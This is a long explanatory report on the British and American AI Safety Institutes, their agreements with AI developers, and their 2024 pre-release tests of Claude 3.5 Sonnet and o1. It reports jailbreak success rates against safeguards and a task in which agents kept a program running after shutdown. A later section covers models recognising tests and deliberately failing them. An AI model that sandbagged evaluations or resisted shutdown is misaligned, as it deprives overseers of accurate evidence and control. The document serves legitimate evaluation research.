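In April 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced a Foundation Model Taskforce. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce was meant to develop Britain's capability in foundation models faster, and the £100 million was start-up funding, separate from £900 million for computing equipment. UKAuthority's *Government to set up expert AI taskforce* mentions an early focus on public services and a wish for "sovereign" capabilities, meaning ones Britain would control. Safety was therefore one of several original purposes for the £100 million, which ministers later described as spending on AI safety.

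Ministers modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. It mixed officials with people from industry and reported directly to Sunak and Donelan. In June they chose Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, to lead it. Sunak described the taskforce as "empowered with authority and agility" in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth had published an essay that spring urging developers to slow their race towards what he called "God-like AI". Under him, the taskforce concentrated on the risks of the most capable models. By September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce.

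Hogarth recruited from universities and AI companies. Yarin Gal, a machine learning professor at Oxford, became the first research director. The advisory board included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and Paul Christiano, an American researcher whose organisation was already testing models for dangerous abilities. In June, Sunak had also obtained a promise from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to give the taskforce early or priority access to their models for safety research.

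### The institute launched at Bletchley Park

Sunak announced on 26 October 2023 that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. It launched a week later, on the second day of an international summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* names the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind among the institute's first partners. Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the taskforce's research team became the institute's first staff. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the rest of the taskforce's work stayed with policy officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. They would look for uses of AI in public services and build up British capabilities, while the institute did safety research and testing.

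In the founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the institute a mission to "minimise surprise" when AI advanced suddenly. The institute would evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic research on AI safety, and pass information between governments, companies, researchers and the public.

They expected the first evaluations to cover four subjects:

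- **Dual-use capabilities:** whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime, run a disinformation campaign, or acquire chemical or biological weapons.
- **Societal impacts:** psychological harm, manipulation, biased answers and effects on democracy, some of which evaluators could study only after people had begun to use a model.
- **System safety and security:** how easily an attacker could get past a model's safeguards or steal its weights.
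- **Loss of control:** whether a model could deceive the people supervising it, copy itself, adapt to their attempts to intervene, or help build a more powerful successor.

There were several arguments for doing this in government. Companies tested their own models to no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Ministers could not write sensible rules for a technology they did not understand. Some tests also require secrets that the state does not share with private firms, because an evaluator has to know the correct answer to judge a model's advice about a weapon. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Donelan (2023) added that private organisations running such tests could face legal trouble.

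Competition law and trade secrets restrict what rival developers can tell each other, so one company may not learn of a danger that another has found. The department also thought the institute could act as a "trusted intermediary" that collected such information and passed on what was appropriate.

The institute had no regulatory powers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the institute would not declare any system "safe", take responsibility for release decisions, or set government regulation. Officials also conceded that evaluations might fail to find the limits of a model's abilities, a problem they called the "evaluation-capability gap". A tester who writes poor prompts or gives the model poor tools will underestimate what a more skilful user could get from it. This gap would have made a government certificate of safety hard to defend. But because the institute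 gave no verdict, each company was left to decide what the results meant.

Ministers promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. In the founding document, the government gave no annual figure but promised the institute priority use of a new national pool of computing power, including Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at Bristol. This was an advantage because safety research and large-scale automated testing both need many expensive chips.

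Access to models remained voluntary. The companies had promised it to the taskforce, and the department said only that it would "seek" the same for the institute. The department also planned to bring in staff on secondment from AI companies. These people would know how frontier models work, which few civil servants did in 2023. But a tester who expects to return to a developer has a reason not to embarrass it.

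By its third progress report, in February 2024, the AI Safety Institute had begun pre-deployment testing for harmful capabilities, less than eight months after the team started work. At about the same time, it published a description of its approach to evaluations, in which it reported having two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations. But Politico reported in April that many companies had still not given the institute early access to their most advanced models. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common rules and procedures. In May the institute made Inspect, its software for running evaluations, publicly available and announced an office in San Francisco, close to the developers. It then had just over 30 technical staff in London.

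### The American announcement and the text of the order

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official Federal Register text of Executive Order 14110, never mentions an AI Safety Institute, although the American institute is often described as a creation of that order. The order did set up the White House AI Council (section 12) and required the secretary of homeland security to establish an "Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board" (section 4.3), a committee of advisers on infrastructure whose name is easy to confuse with the institute's.

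In Section 4.1 of his executive order, Biden asked NIST only for guidelines, benchmarks and help with testing environments, not to test companies' models before release. An institute was a reasonable way to organise the work, but NIST could have done it with existing offices.

The Commerce Department created the institute. Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the plan on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, while they were in Britain for the summit. The Department of Commerce (2023) said that it would establish the institute through NIST to "support the responsibilities" that the order had given the department. Its press release was headed "At the Direction of President Biden", so the president clearly wanted the institute, but the order does not contain that direction and Congress had passed no statute creating the institute. It was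 an office inside NIST, which already had legal authority to do research on AI measurement and standards.

When Trump took office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order. This did not close the institute, because the order had not created it, but the institute had used the order to justify its existence. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which told his advisers to review "all policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions taken pursuant to" the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025). The institute had no statute giving it duties that only Congress could remove, so the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was able to re-establish it under another name in June 2025 without a vote in Congress.

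### Leadership, money and strategy

In February 2024 Raimondo appointed the institute's first leaders (Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). Elizabeth Kelly, the director, had advised Biden on economic policy at the White House. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, was a NIST scientist who had led the work on the AI Risk Management Framework. In April Raimondo added five people, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Christiano had by then advised the British taskforce, and the evaluation team he had started at the Alignment Research Center had become METR, a private evaluator.

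The American institute had much less money than the British one. In March 2024 Congress allowed it $10 million. Sunak had announced £100 million (roughly $125 million), although not all of that was for testing and it was not an annual budget. The Biden administration asked Congress for more, but congressional appropriators were cutting NIST's budget. In October the White House added to the institute's duties without adding to its funds.

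The plans for the institute also changed during its first year. In November 2023 the Department of Commerce described a body that would help develop standards for testing, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide testing environments for researchers. These tasks were close to NIST's traditional work. The strategy that Kelly's team published in May 2024 set three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread good safety practices, and to support other institutions working on the subject. The first goal now included testing advanced models before release. The institute reasoned that it could not write credible guidance on measuring dangerous capabilities unless it had measured some itself.

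### The consortium

NIST also wanted help from outside government. Its Federal Register notice of 2 November 2023, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (NIST, 2023), invited organisations to join a consortium attached to the new institute. They had a month to send letters describing what they could contribute, such as technical expertise or space to host researchers and workshops.

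Raimondo launched the consortium on 8 February 2024 with more than 200 members, according to Mission Critical's *White House announces consortium dedicated to AI safety*. They included the leading AI developers, companies that used AI, universities and civil society groups. In members' statements published by NIST, Elizabeth Barnes, the head of METR, welcomed a step "towards empirical risk-mitigation", and another member hoped to make AI in healthcare safer. These aims are rather different, because METR studies what the most capable models might do if nobody can control them, while a hospital supplier mostly needs to know whether a narrower product works reliably on patients.

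NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* explains that members had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). A CRADA is a standard federal contract for joint research between a government laboratory and an outside organisation. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities but may not pay its partner, so consortium members bore their own costs. Organisations that the law bars from signing a CRADA could join under a separate agreement. Signing did not oblige a developer to submit a model for testing.

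The members divided their work among five groups, which LF AI & Data, an open-source software foundation that took part, lists as follows:

| Working group | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | Managing the risks of generative AI |
| 2 | Synthetic data and content |
| 3 | Evaluating capabilities |
| 4 | Red-teaming |
| 5 | Safety and security |

The groups worked on subjects that closely matched the guidance Biden had ordered from NIST, and they were meant to contribute expertise to it. In 2024 NIST published documents on generative AI risks, synthetic content and the misuse of dual-use models. It is hard to tell how much the consortium contributed to any of them, because NIST issued them under its own name and also took comments from the public. The members met in person for the first time in December 2024, at the University of Maryland. NIST then described their work as collaborative research across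 the five areas.

A body of this size was well suited to drafting guidance, since a test method is more likely to become a standard if its future users help write it. But no developer would willingly show an unreleased model to an organisation that included its competitors, so the institute needed private agreements with companies to examine such models.

The consortium has continued since the institute was renamed. NIST said in a 2026 notice that the consortium had brought together more than 280 organisations. It is now called the NIST AI Consortium, without "safety" in its name, and NIST invites letters of interest from organisations that want to join. Those it accepts still sign a CRADA.

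### The agreement between the institutes, April 2024

Raimondo and Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. Such a memorandum records what the parties intend to do and is not normally binding. The two institutes agreed to align their scientific approaches, share information about the capabilities and risks of models, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model, and consider exchanging staff.

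An agreed method would reduce duplication for the companies, since a developer a few weeks from a launch has little time to support two sets of government tests. It also addressed Clegg's complaint, at least in principle. The Americans were attracted by the experience of the British team, which had been working since the previous summer and had already tested models when Kelly's institute was still hiring. But the memorandum could not give either government access that a company had refused.

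### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024

The American institute got its own access in August, when NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each set out a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also work together on research into how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks.

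The American institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest improvements to the companies. Its staff could therefore draw on the larger British team when they evaluated a model.

NIST's announcement left out many details that determine how useful such access is. NIST did not say how many days the testers would get, or whether they would see a version of the model without safeguards, which they would need to measure its abilities as well as its refusals. It also did not explain what would happen if the institute found something alarming and the company disagreed. The agreements, which Kelly called "just the start", covered only two developers. Google and Meta had also promised the White House in July 2023 that outsiders would test their models, but they did not sign.

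Even so, the agreements were a clear advance on the July 2023 commitments, in which companies had promised to admit independent experts of their own choosing. A named government body now had written terms and expected to receive each major model.

### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden had asked for a national security memorandum on AI in Executive Order 14110, and he signed it on 24 October 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is mostly about how defence and intelligence agencies should adopt AI and protect American developers from spies. The executive order had left the institute's role in testing open, and Section 3.3 of the memorandum made the institute the government's main point of contact with private developers for voluntary testing before and after release.

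Biden assigned the institute to lead unclassified tests, except on nuclear risks. Agencies with the relevant classified information would run classified tests in parallel.

| Risk | Unclassified testing | Classified testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | US AI Safety Institute | National Security Agency (NSA), to be ready by 21 February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | Energy Department, to seek to be ready by 21 February 2025 |
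| Chemical and biological weapons | US AI Safety Institute | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute to produce a plan by 22 May 2025; Energy to start a pilot project by 21 July 2025 |
| Models acting autonomously | US AI Safety Institute | No agency assigned |
| Privacy, discrimination and free expression | US AI Safety Institute, where appropriate | No agency assigned |

The division of work matched the agencies' existing expertise. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, breaks into foreign computer networks and defends the government's most sensitive ones, so its staff can judge whether a model's advice would help a real attacker. The NSA was to build rapid, systematic tests through its AI Security Center. The Energy Department was to work mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

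The nuclear tests had the most detailed instructions. The department had to create automated tests and a way for experts to red-team a model by hand, in facilities able to handle secret weapons data. It then had to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model by 22 April 2025, within 30 days of receiving the model. Testers would examine the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training to bring out its abilities. Biden also asked for legal and technical arrangements to move companies' models securely into these facilities. This requires more of developers than ordinary testing, in which they can usually keep the model on their own computers and let evaluators send it questions.

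Biden asked for a plan before any classified testing of AI models for chemical and biological weapons risks. Officials had to consider, among other things, how to ensure that "evaluations and simulations are not misconstrued as offensive capability development". The concern is reasonable, because a government team that secretly checks whether an AI model can design a better pathogen does some of the same things as a weapons programme, and other countries must rely on its word about the purpose.

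The institute had several deadlines. By 22 April 2025, "subject to private sector cooperation", it was to pursue preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests had to cover offensive cyber operations, biological and chemical weapons, and autonomous malicious behaviour. They also had to examine whether a model could automate the development of other models with such abilities. The minimum of two models matched the number of companies that had signed agreements with the institute.

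By the same date, the institute had to publish guidance for developers on measuring and managing these risks, and to develop or recommend benchmarks for more general abilities such as mathematics and writing code. By July it was to send the president its first annual report, summarizing its findings and assessing whether the test methods were good enough.

Other agencies had to send the institute the results of any AI safety tests within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If any agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would normally tell the developer and recommend what to do. This spared companies conflicting warnings from several parts of the government. It also meant that the most serious warnings would come from the institute, which had no power over releases, although the White House could still follow them up.

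The institute did not evaluate models that the government wanted to use for national security. The agency that planned to use them remained responsible for that. A developer might therefore deal with the institute over the dangers of a public release and with the Pentagon over a contract for the same model.

Biden signed the memorandum twelve days before voters elected Trump. Every deadline in section 3.3 fell after Biden's term ended on 20 January 2025, the earliest by a month, so meeting them depended on officials whom the next president would appoint. Later policy kept the memorandum's division of work, in which a civilian body deals with companies and security agencies test in secret, but Trump rescinded the memorandum in 2026.

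### The TRAINS Taskforce

The institute had one quick way to carry out the memorandum before the change of government, which was to bring the agencies together. On 20 November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members:

- the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA
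- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories
- Homeland Security, with its civilian cyber defence arm, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)
- the National Institutes of Health, which brought expertise in biology and medicine

The members were to work together to develop new test methods, assess national security risks, and take part in red-teaming exercises. The subjects included those in the memorandum, along with critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. This gave an institute with $10 million access to specialists and laboratories it could not have paid for. NIST's scientists knew how to design a reliable measurement, but they needed a weapons laboratory to identify the important questions about plutonium.

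A taskforce like TRAINS has no power over its members. Each agency kept its own staff, budget and priorities, and could assign its best people to other work. TRAINS nevertheless outlasted the documents it was based on. NIST said in May 2026 that the taskforce had continued to expand under the institute's successor and included people from more than ten agencies.

### The two institutes at the end of 2024

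| | UK AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Legal basis | Ministers' decision; no statute | Commerce Department's decision, using NIST's existing powers; no statute of its own |
| Money | £100 million for the original taskforce, and a conditional promise of yearly funding to 2030 | $10 million from Congress in March 2024 |
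| Staff | More than 30 technical staff by May 2024, and growing | Seven senior leaders named by April 2024, and a smaller team that relied on NIST and other agencies |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary promises, first made to the taskforce by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic | Written but voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Secret expertise | Help from the defence and intelligence services | Members of TRAINS, including the NSA and the nuclear weapons laboratories |

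The British institute had more money and started several months earlier. The American institute had the companies in its own country and could call on far more laboratories, if other agencies chose to help. Developers in both countries could stop cooperating at any time.

The two institutes' legal bases look equally weak, but they carried different political risks. The Labour government that took office in Britain in July 2024 kept the institute its Conservative predecessor had founded. In the United States, the institute's work had become closely associated with an executive order that Trump had promised during his campaign to cancel. Committees in both houses of Congress approved bills in 2024 that would have given the American institute a basis in statute, but neither became law before the session ended in January 2025.

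## The first government tests of unreleased models, 2024

In May 2024, UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* announced the institute's first published test results, which came from models already available to the public. The institute also tested a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June. It shared the results with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), according to an Anthropic document quoted in the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. In the autumn, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published long technical reports on both.

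The scores in those reports are now out of date. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later said that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2026, UK AISI found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months. The 2024 reports are still among the most detailed public descriptions of how a government tests a model before release.

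### How an evaluation proceeds

An evaluation begins with an agreement on access. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, UK AISI asked for the version a company planned to release and a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wanted to switch other safeguards on and off, train the model further, and talk regularly with the company's engineers.

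Developers and government testers both have secrets to protect. UK AISI gave each company and exercise a code name and restricted information to named staff. It also wanted companies to guarantee they would not log its tests, because a developer that kept the questions could train a later model on them, even by accident. The institute kept its methods confidential for a similar reason.

The testers then choose which risks to examine. UK AISI focused on severe harms and on subjects where government had special expertise, such as chemical and biological weapons. For each risk, it tried to describe how a model's ability could lead to harm, because that path determines what to test. For example, if officials worry about an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should resemble what such a person would type.

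Evaluators use several kinds of task to test models. Question sets are inexpensive and cover many topics. In agent tasks, the model uses software tools to reach a goal over many steps. Experts can also question a model by hand. In a human uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search. Uplift studies give the best evidence of what a model adds, but they are slow. Some dangerous abilities are too risky to test directly, so evaluators test a harmless substitute and have to show that it is a good one.

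Before it received a model, UK AISI wrote and reviewed its tests and a draft of the final report, a practice it called preregistration. Staff could then spend their time running the tests once access began.

They started with a separate development set of tasks, on which they looked for faulty tools and confusing instructions. If they had made these adjustments on the real test tasks, they would have inflated the scores. They then ran the full set. In an agent task, each step works as follows:

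1. The testing software sends the model a description of the task and the available tools, with a record of everything the model has done so far.
2. The model replies with a proposed action, usually after some written reasoning.
3. The software carries out the action on an isolated virtual computer and adds the result to the record.

The cycle repeats until the model finishes the task or reaches a limit on steps.

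A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the testers repeat each task. "Pass@1" is the average success rate on a single attempt, and "Pass@10" is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in ten attempts. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, then:

probability of at least one success in *N* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Pass@10 counts a task as solved if a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, so a model that solves a puzzle 10% of the time has a 65% chance of passing. The measure suits a task like breaking into a computer, where an attacker can see whether an attempt worked and try again. It would exaggerate the danger if one failed attempt alerted the victim.

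The institutes compared each model's scores with people's results on the same tasks where they had them, and otherwise with older models' results on the same tests. Software can easily check some answers, such as a number or a password. Another language model usually grades open-ended answers by following experts' instructions, and people check samples of its grading. Staff then review the results and send their findings to the developer.

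UK AISI planned three tiers of testing, in which worrying results at one tier would trigger the next. It expected automated tests to take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. A standard round with some manual work would take another one to two weeks, and the deepest round, with full expert red-teaming, would take several weeks.

### Inspect

The British institute built Inspect to run these tests, and both institutes used it for parts of the joint work. The software's documentation, UK AISI's *Inspect*, divides an evaluation into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the questions and the correct answers or grading instructions. The solver is the procedure for getting an answer and may be a single prompt or a long agent task. The scorer grades the result.

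The documentation illustrates this with a test of whether a model can follow other people's false beliefs. In it, Hannah puts a sweater in one place after Noah leaves the room, and the model must work out where someone will look for it. The solver prompts the model to reason, answer and then criticise its answer, and a second model grades the result. A tester can run the same evaluation on another company's model by changing one line. Inspect also logs each attempt, isolates the code that models write, and lets people try the computing tasks to provide a human baseline.

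Because Inspect is open source, a developer or an academic can repeat a public test and look for mistakes in it. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports more than 240 contributors to Inspect and more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research replaced its own testing framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, and METR built its testing platform on it. Inspect also works with private datasets, so the institute could keep its most sensitive questions secret.

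### The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, cyber tasks, software development and safeguards. They compared it with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o, although not every test included all three. In their second report, on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered the same areas except safeguards, and added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison. The main results outside biology and safeguards were:

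| Test | Measure | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber challenges | Pass@10 | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK cyber, non-expert level | Pass@10 | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK cyber, apprentice level | Pass@10 | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US machine learning tasks | Average score | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK software engineering | Pass@1 | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
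| UK machine learning | Pass@1 | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| UK general reasoning | Pass@1 | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The summary of the o1 report puts o1's score on the apprentice tasks at 46%, but the detailed results and the summary on NIST's website both put it at 36%.

Both institutes tested the models' cyber skills with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model breaks into a target system to find a hidden string of characters. The US institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions, and gave each model ten attempts of up to 100 messages. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and rated each by the skill a person would need to solve it. The skill levels included "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and "apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

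Several of the differences in the table are tiny. On the American test, a score of 32.5% means 13 challenges solved, and 35% means 14. The standard error, which indicates how much a score might change with a different selection of challenges, was about seven percentage points. On the British apprentice tasks, the upgraded Sonnet solved five out of 14 and its predecessor solved four.

On the American test, o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. But no model in either report solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

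British experts also examined some of Sonnet's failures by giving it hints. In one difficult task, it regularly found two of three security flaws but couldn't exploit the crucial cryptographic one, even with help. In another, the testers supplied the right strategy and part of the code, and Sonnet still failed to write a working attack. These failures are better evidence of a real limit than a score of zero alone, because the testers had ruled out some simpler explanations, such as a misunderstanding of the task.

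US AISI gave both models 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public test of practical biology research skills with results from PhD-level experts. The upgraded Sonnet did worse than the experts at planning DNA cloning, correcting laboratory procedures and reading scientific figures. It did about as well as them at reading tables and, with software for analysing DNA, slightly better on questions about genetic sequences. In the main test, o1 matched the experts only on tables. It also matched them on cloning when US AISI ran it 20 times on each question and took its most common answer.

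A model can get multiple-choice questions right by eliminating wrong answers, so US AISI rewrote 200 of the sequence questions to make o1 supply its own answers. o1's accuracy generally fell. Many of its mistakes were very small, such as answering 380 when the correct length was 379.

US AISI noted that its questions concerned ordinary research, and it remained uncertain what o1's scores meant for the risk of biological weapons. UK AISI also tested biology but did not publish its findings, so outsiders saw only the less sensitive part of the evidence.

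**Software and AI development.** The Americans asked the models to improve nine machine learning programs, including one that identifies sea creatures in underwater photographs. They converted each result to a common scale:

score = (model's result − starting result) ÷ (best human result − starting result)

The British testers used 14 families of tasks, over half of them adapted from METR's. The tasks take human experts between five minutes and 20 hours. In one family, an agent had to keep a program writing to a file after the agent was shut down, even if an adversary tried to stop the program. The o1 model succeeded in 11% of attempts and the upgraded Sonnet in 21%. The testers had told the models to do this, so the results measure their ability to resist interference, not whether they would try to do so on their own.

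OpenAI had supplied an early version of o1 that had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their software to help the model recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. o1's 50% on software engineering is therefore a poor guide to how well the released product performs.

The institutes tested Sonnet's refusals with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. When US AISI asked for help with cybercrime, weapons and other illegal activities without a jailbreak, 98% of Sonnet's responses got the lowest score for helpfulness. With each of four jailbreaks, at least half of its responses scored four or five out of five.

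An ordinary model might have refused to read these exchanges, so US AISI used a helpful-only version of Sonnet as the grader. On 50 trial responses, the grader matched the staff's score 32 times and came within one point 47 times. The grader was accurate enough to show that the safeguards failed often, but too imprecise to measure small differences between jailbreaks.

UK AISI reused an attack it had designed for the previous Sonnet. On one set of harmful requests, the new model complied 78% of the time on a single attempt, and it complied with 98% of the requests at least once in five attempts. A simple template for attacking agents raised compliance on another set from 13% to 84%. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

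### Short access and hidden ability

The institutes described their access as "limited" without saying how many days they had. Users have months to find better prompts and tools, which widens the "evaluation-capability gap" that British officials had acknowledged in 2023. A success is stronger evidence of a model's ability than a failure is of its inability, unless the model saw the answer in training. To check for that, UK AISI compared Sonnet's results on public and private cyber challenges. The model did slightly worse on the private ones, but there were too few tasks to tell whether it had memorised public answers.

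The reports show that scores depended heavily on how the tests were run. DNA software improved the models' biology scores, and repairs to two faults in UK AISI's cyber tools improved Sonnet's performance. Between the first and second joint exercises, the upgraded Sonnet's score on British apprentice tasks rose from 36% to 46%, while its score on American machine learning tasks fell from 57% to 49%. The British apprentice set had shrunk by one task, and the Americans had changed the limits on each attempt. Anthropic may also have altered the model slightly before release. The standard errors did not account for such changes in the test software, so outsiders can't conclude much from a ten-point gap.

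The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* raised this problem about the British test in June. It inferred from Anthropic's silence that UK AISI had received only shallow access, and argued that ordinary users with more time might find dangerous abilities that the testers had missed. The inference about access was a guess, and by October US AISI at least had a helpful-only Sonnet for grading. But UK AISI largely accepted the broader point, writing that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to measure the most that a skilled and determined user could get from a model.

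The institutes prepared tests in advance, planned more extensive testing after release, and considered doing most of the work on an earlier "proxy" model similar to the final one. A proxy would give them more time, but they would have to show that it was similar enough. They spent much less on each task than a human would have cost, so a larger budget might have raised the scores. But a higher message limit alone would probably not have helped Sonnet much with the American cyber challenges, since halving the limit from 100 to 50 reduced its success rate by less than one percentage point.

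### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently than it does with customers, for example by failing a dangerous task on purpose or following rules it would otherwise break. Tests would not have been hard to recognize in 2024. In one of its standard prompts, UK AISI told the model that a flag was hidden at a certain web address and asked whether it could find it, which hardly resembles a real cyberattack.

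UK AISI acknowledged in October 2024 that someone might in future manipulate a model to fail particular evaluations. Neither joint report describes a check for deliberate failure. This omission probably mattered less for these two models than it would for later ones, because both models tried a wide range of attacks and solved many tasks when asked. The joint exercises mostly measured what models could do on request, but the omission would be a serious gap in a test of how a model behaves when it appears to be unobserved.

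Some existing methods could help detect a model that is underperforming, though none can prove that a model did its best. Experts who read a transcript or give hints may notice the model abandoning a promising approach for no reason, and further training may bring out an ability the model hasn't shown. More realistic tasks would give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

### Effects on releases and safeguards

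Both reports carried a disclaimer that the results did not indicate whether a model was safe or suitable for release, and neither institute could delay a release. OpenAI (2024) published its own rule with o1, which allowed it to release only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower after adding safeguards. UK AISI argued that its tests still gave governments an empirical basis for deciding whether and how to intervene.

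The companies received the findings before releasing their models, but the public learned them too late to influence either launch. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October, and US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* followed on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes' *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* followed on 18 December.

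Neither company is known to have postponed its release or changed its safeguards because of these two tests. Anthropic released Sonnet even though the testers had repeatedly got past its refusals. That decision was easier to defend in 2024 than it would be now, because the model was still weak at difficult cyber and biology tasks in the published tests. The unpublished British biology results might strengthen or weaken that defence.

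Later testing did affect safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how occasional consultations grew into continuing access for both governments at several stages of development. UK AISI said that it and its American counterpart worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix weaknesses. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the findings led Anthropic to change its defences. The article's title also indicates that Anthropic, after years of cooperation, withheld its latest Claude model from UK testing before release.

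## Other national institutes and their international network, 2024 to 2026

Britain and the United States could test unreleased models in 2024 because a few companies had agreed to let them. Governments that set up institutes later had smaller budgets, and most had few leading developers at home to negotiate with. Their institutes have mostly built up technical skills, coordinated experts and compared test methods through an international network. The European Union instead gave its AI Office a legal right to inspect models, which has applied since August 2026.

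### Testing bodies, coordinators and regulators

Singapore, South Korea and Australia have technical testing bodies, which employ or borrow people to run evaluations. Singapore moved quickly because it already had a suitable research centre, the Digital Trust Centre, which opened at Nanyang Technological University in 2022. The government designated it the country's AI safety institute in May 2024. South Korea put its institute inside a state electronics laboratory. Its AI statute, in force since January 2026, authorises the science ministry to run the institute.

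Australia joined the international network a year before it announced its own institute. For one of the network's exercises, it brought in specialists from the national science agency, a university and three smaller organisations, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

Japan, France and India rely more on coordination. Japan's institute is a small secretariat inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, with a council and a steering committee above it. France's institute, INESIA, links the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government team that specialises in digital regulation, without creating a new legal entity. India has a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which universities and other partners carry out the projects.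 This is an inexpensive way to get expert help, but the partners keep their own priorities, as the agencies in the American TRAINS Taskforce do.

Canada's institute falls between these two types. It belongs to the federal industry ministry, and much of its research goes through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funds academics.

An arm of a regulator can require companies to cooperate, and the EU AI Office is the clearest example. China also has compulsory checks, but its safety researchers do not run them. Since August 2023 the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, has required companies to assess and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. These checks deal largely with prohibited content, including political speech, and much less with whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Universities, laboratories and bodies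 such as the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance study that kind of danger. Several of them formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, partly to represent Chinese experts abroad.

| Body | How it began | Host | Money or staff | What it can test or demand | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Government decision, February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | About 23 people at an early count | Tests by agreement; writes guidance | Network member |
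| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Government announcement, May 2024; opened that November | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Planned 10–20 billion won a year and at least 30 staff | Tests by agreement | Network member, now with a basis in statute |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Designation of an existing centre, May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | S$10 million a year | Tests by agreement | Network member; helped lead all three joint exercises |
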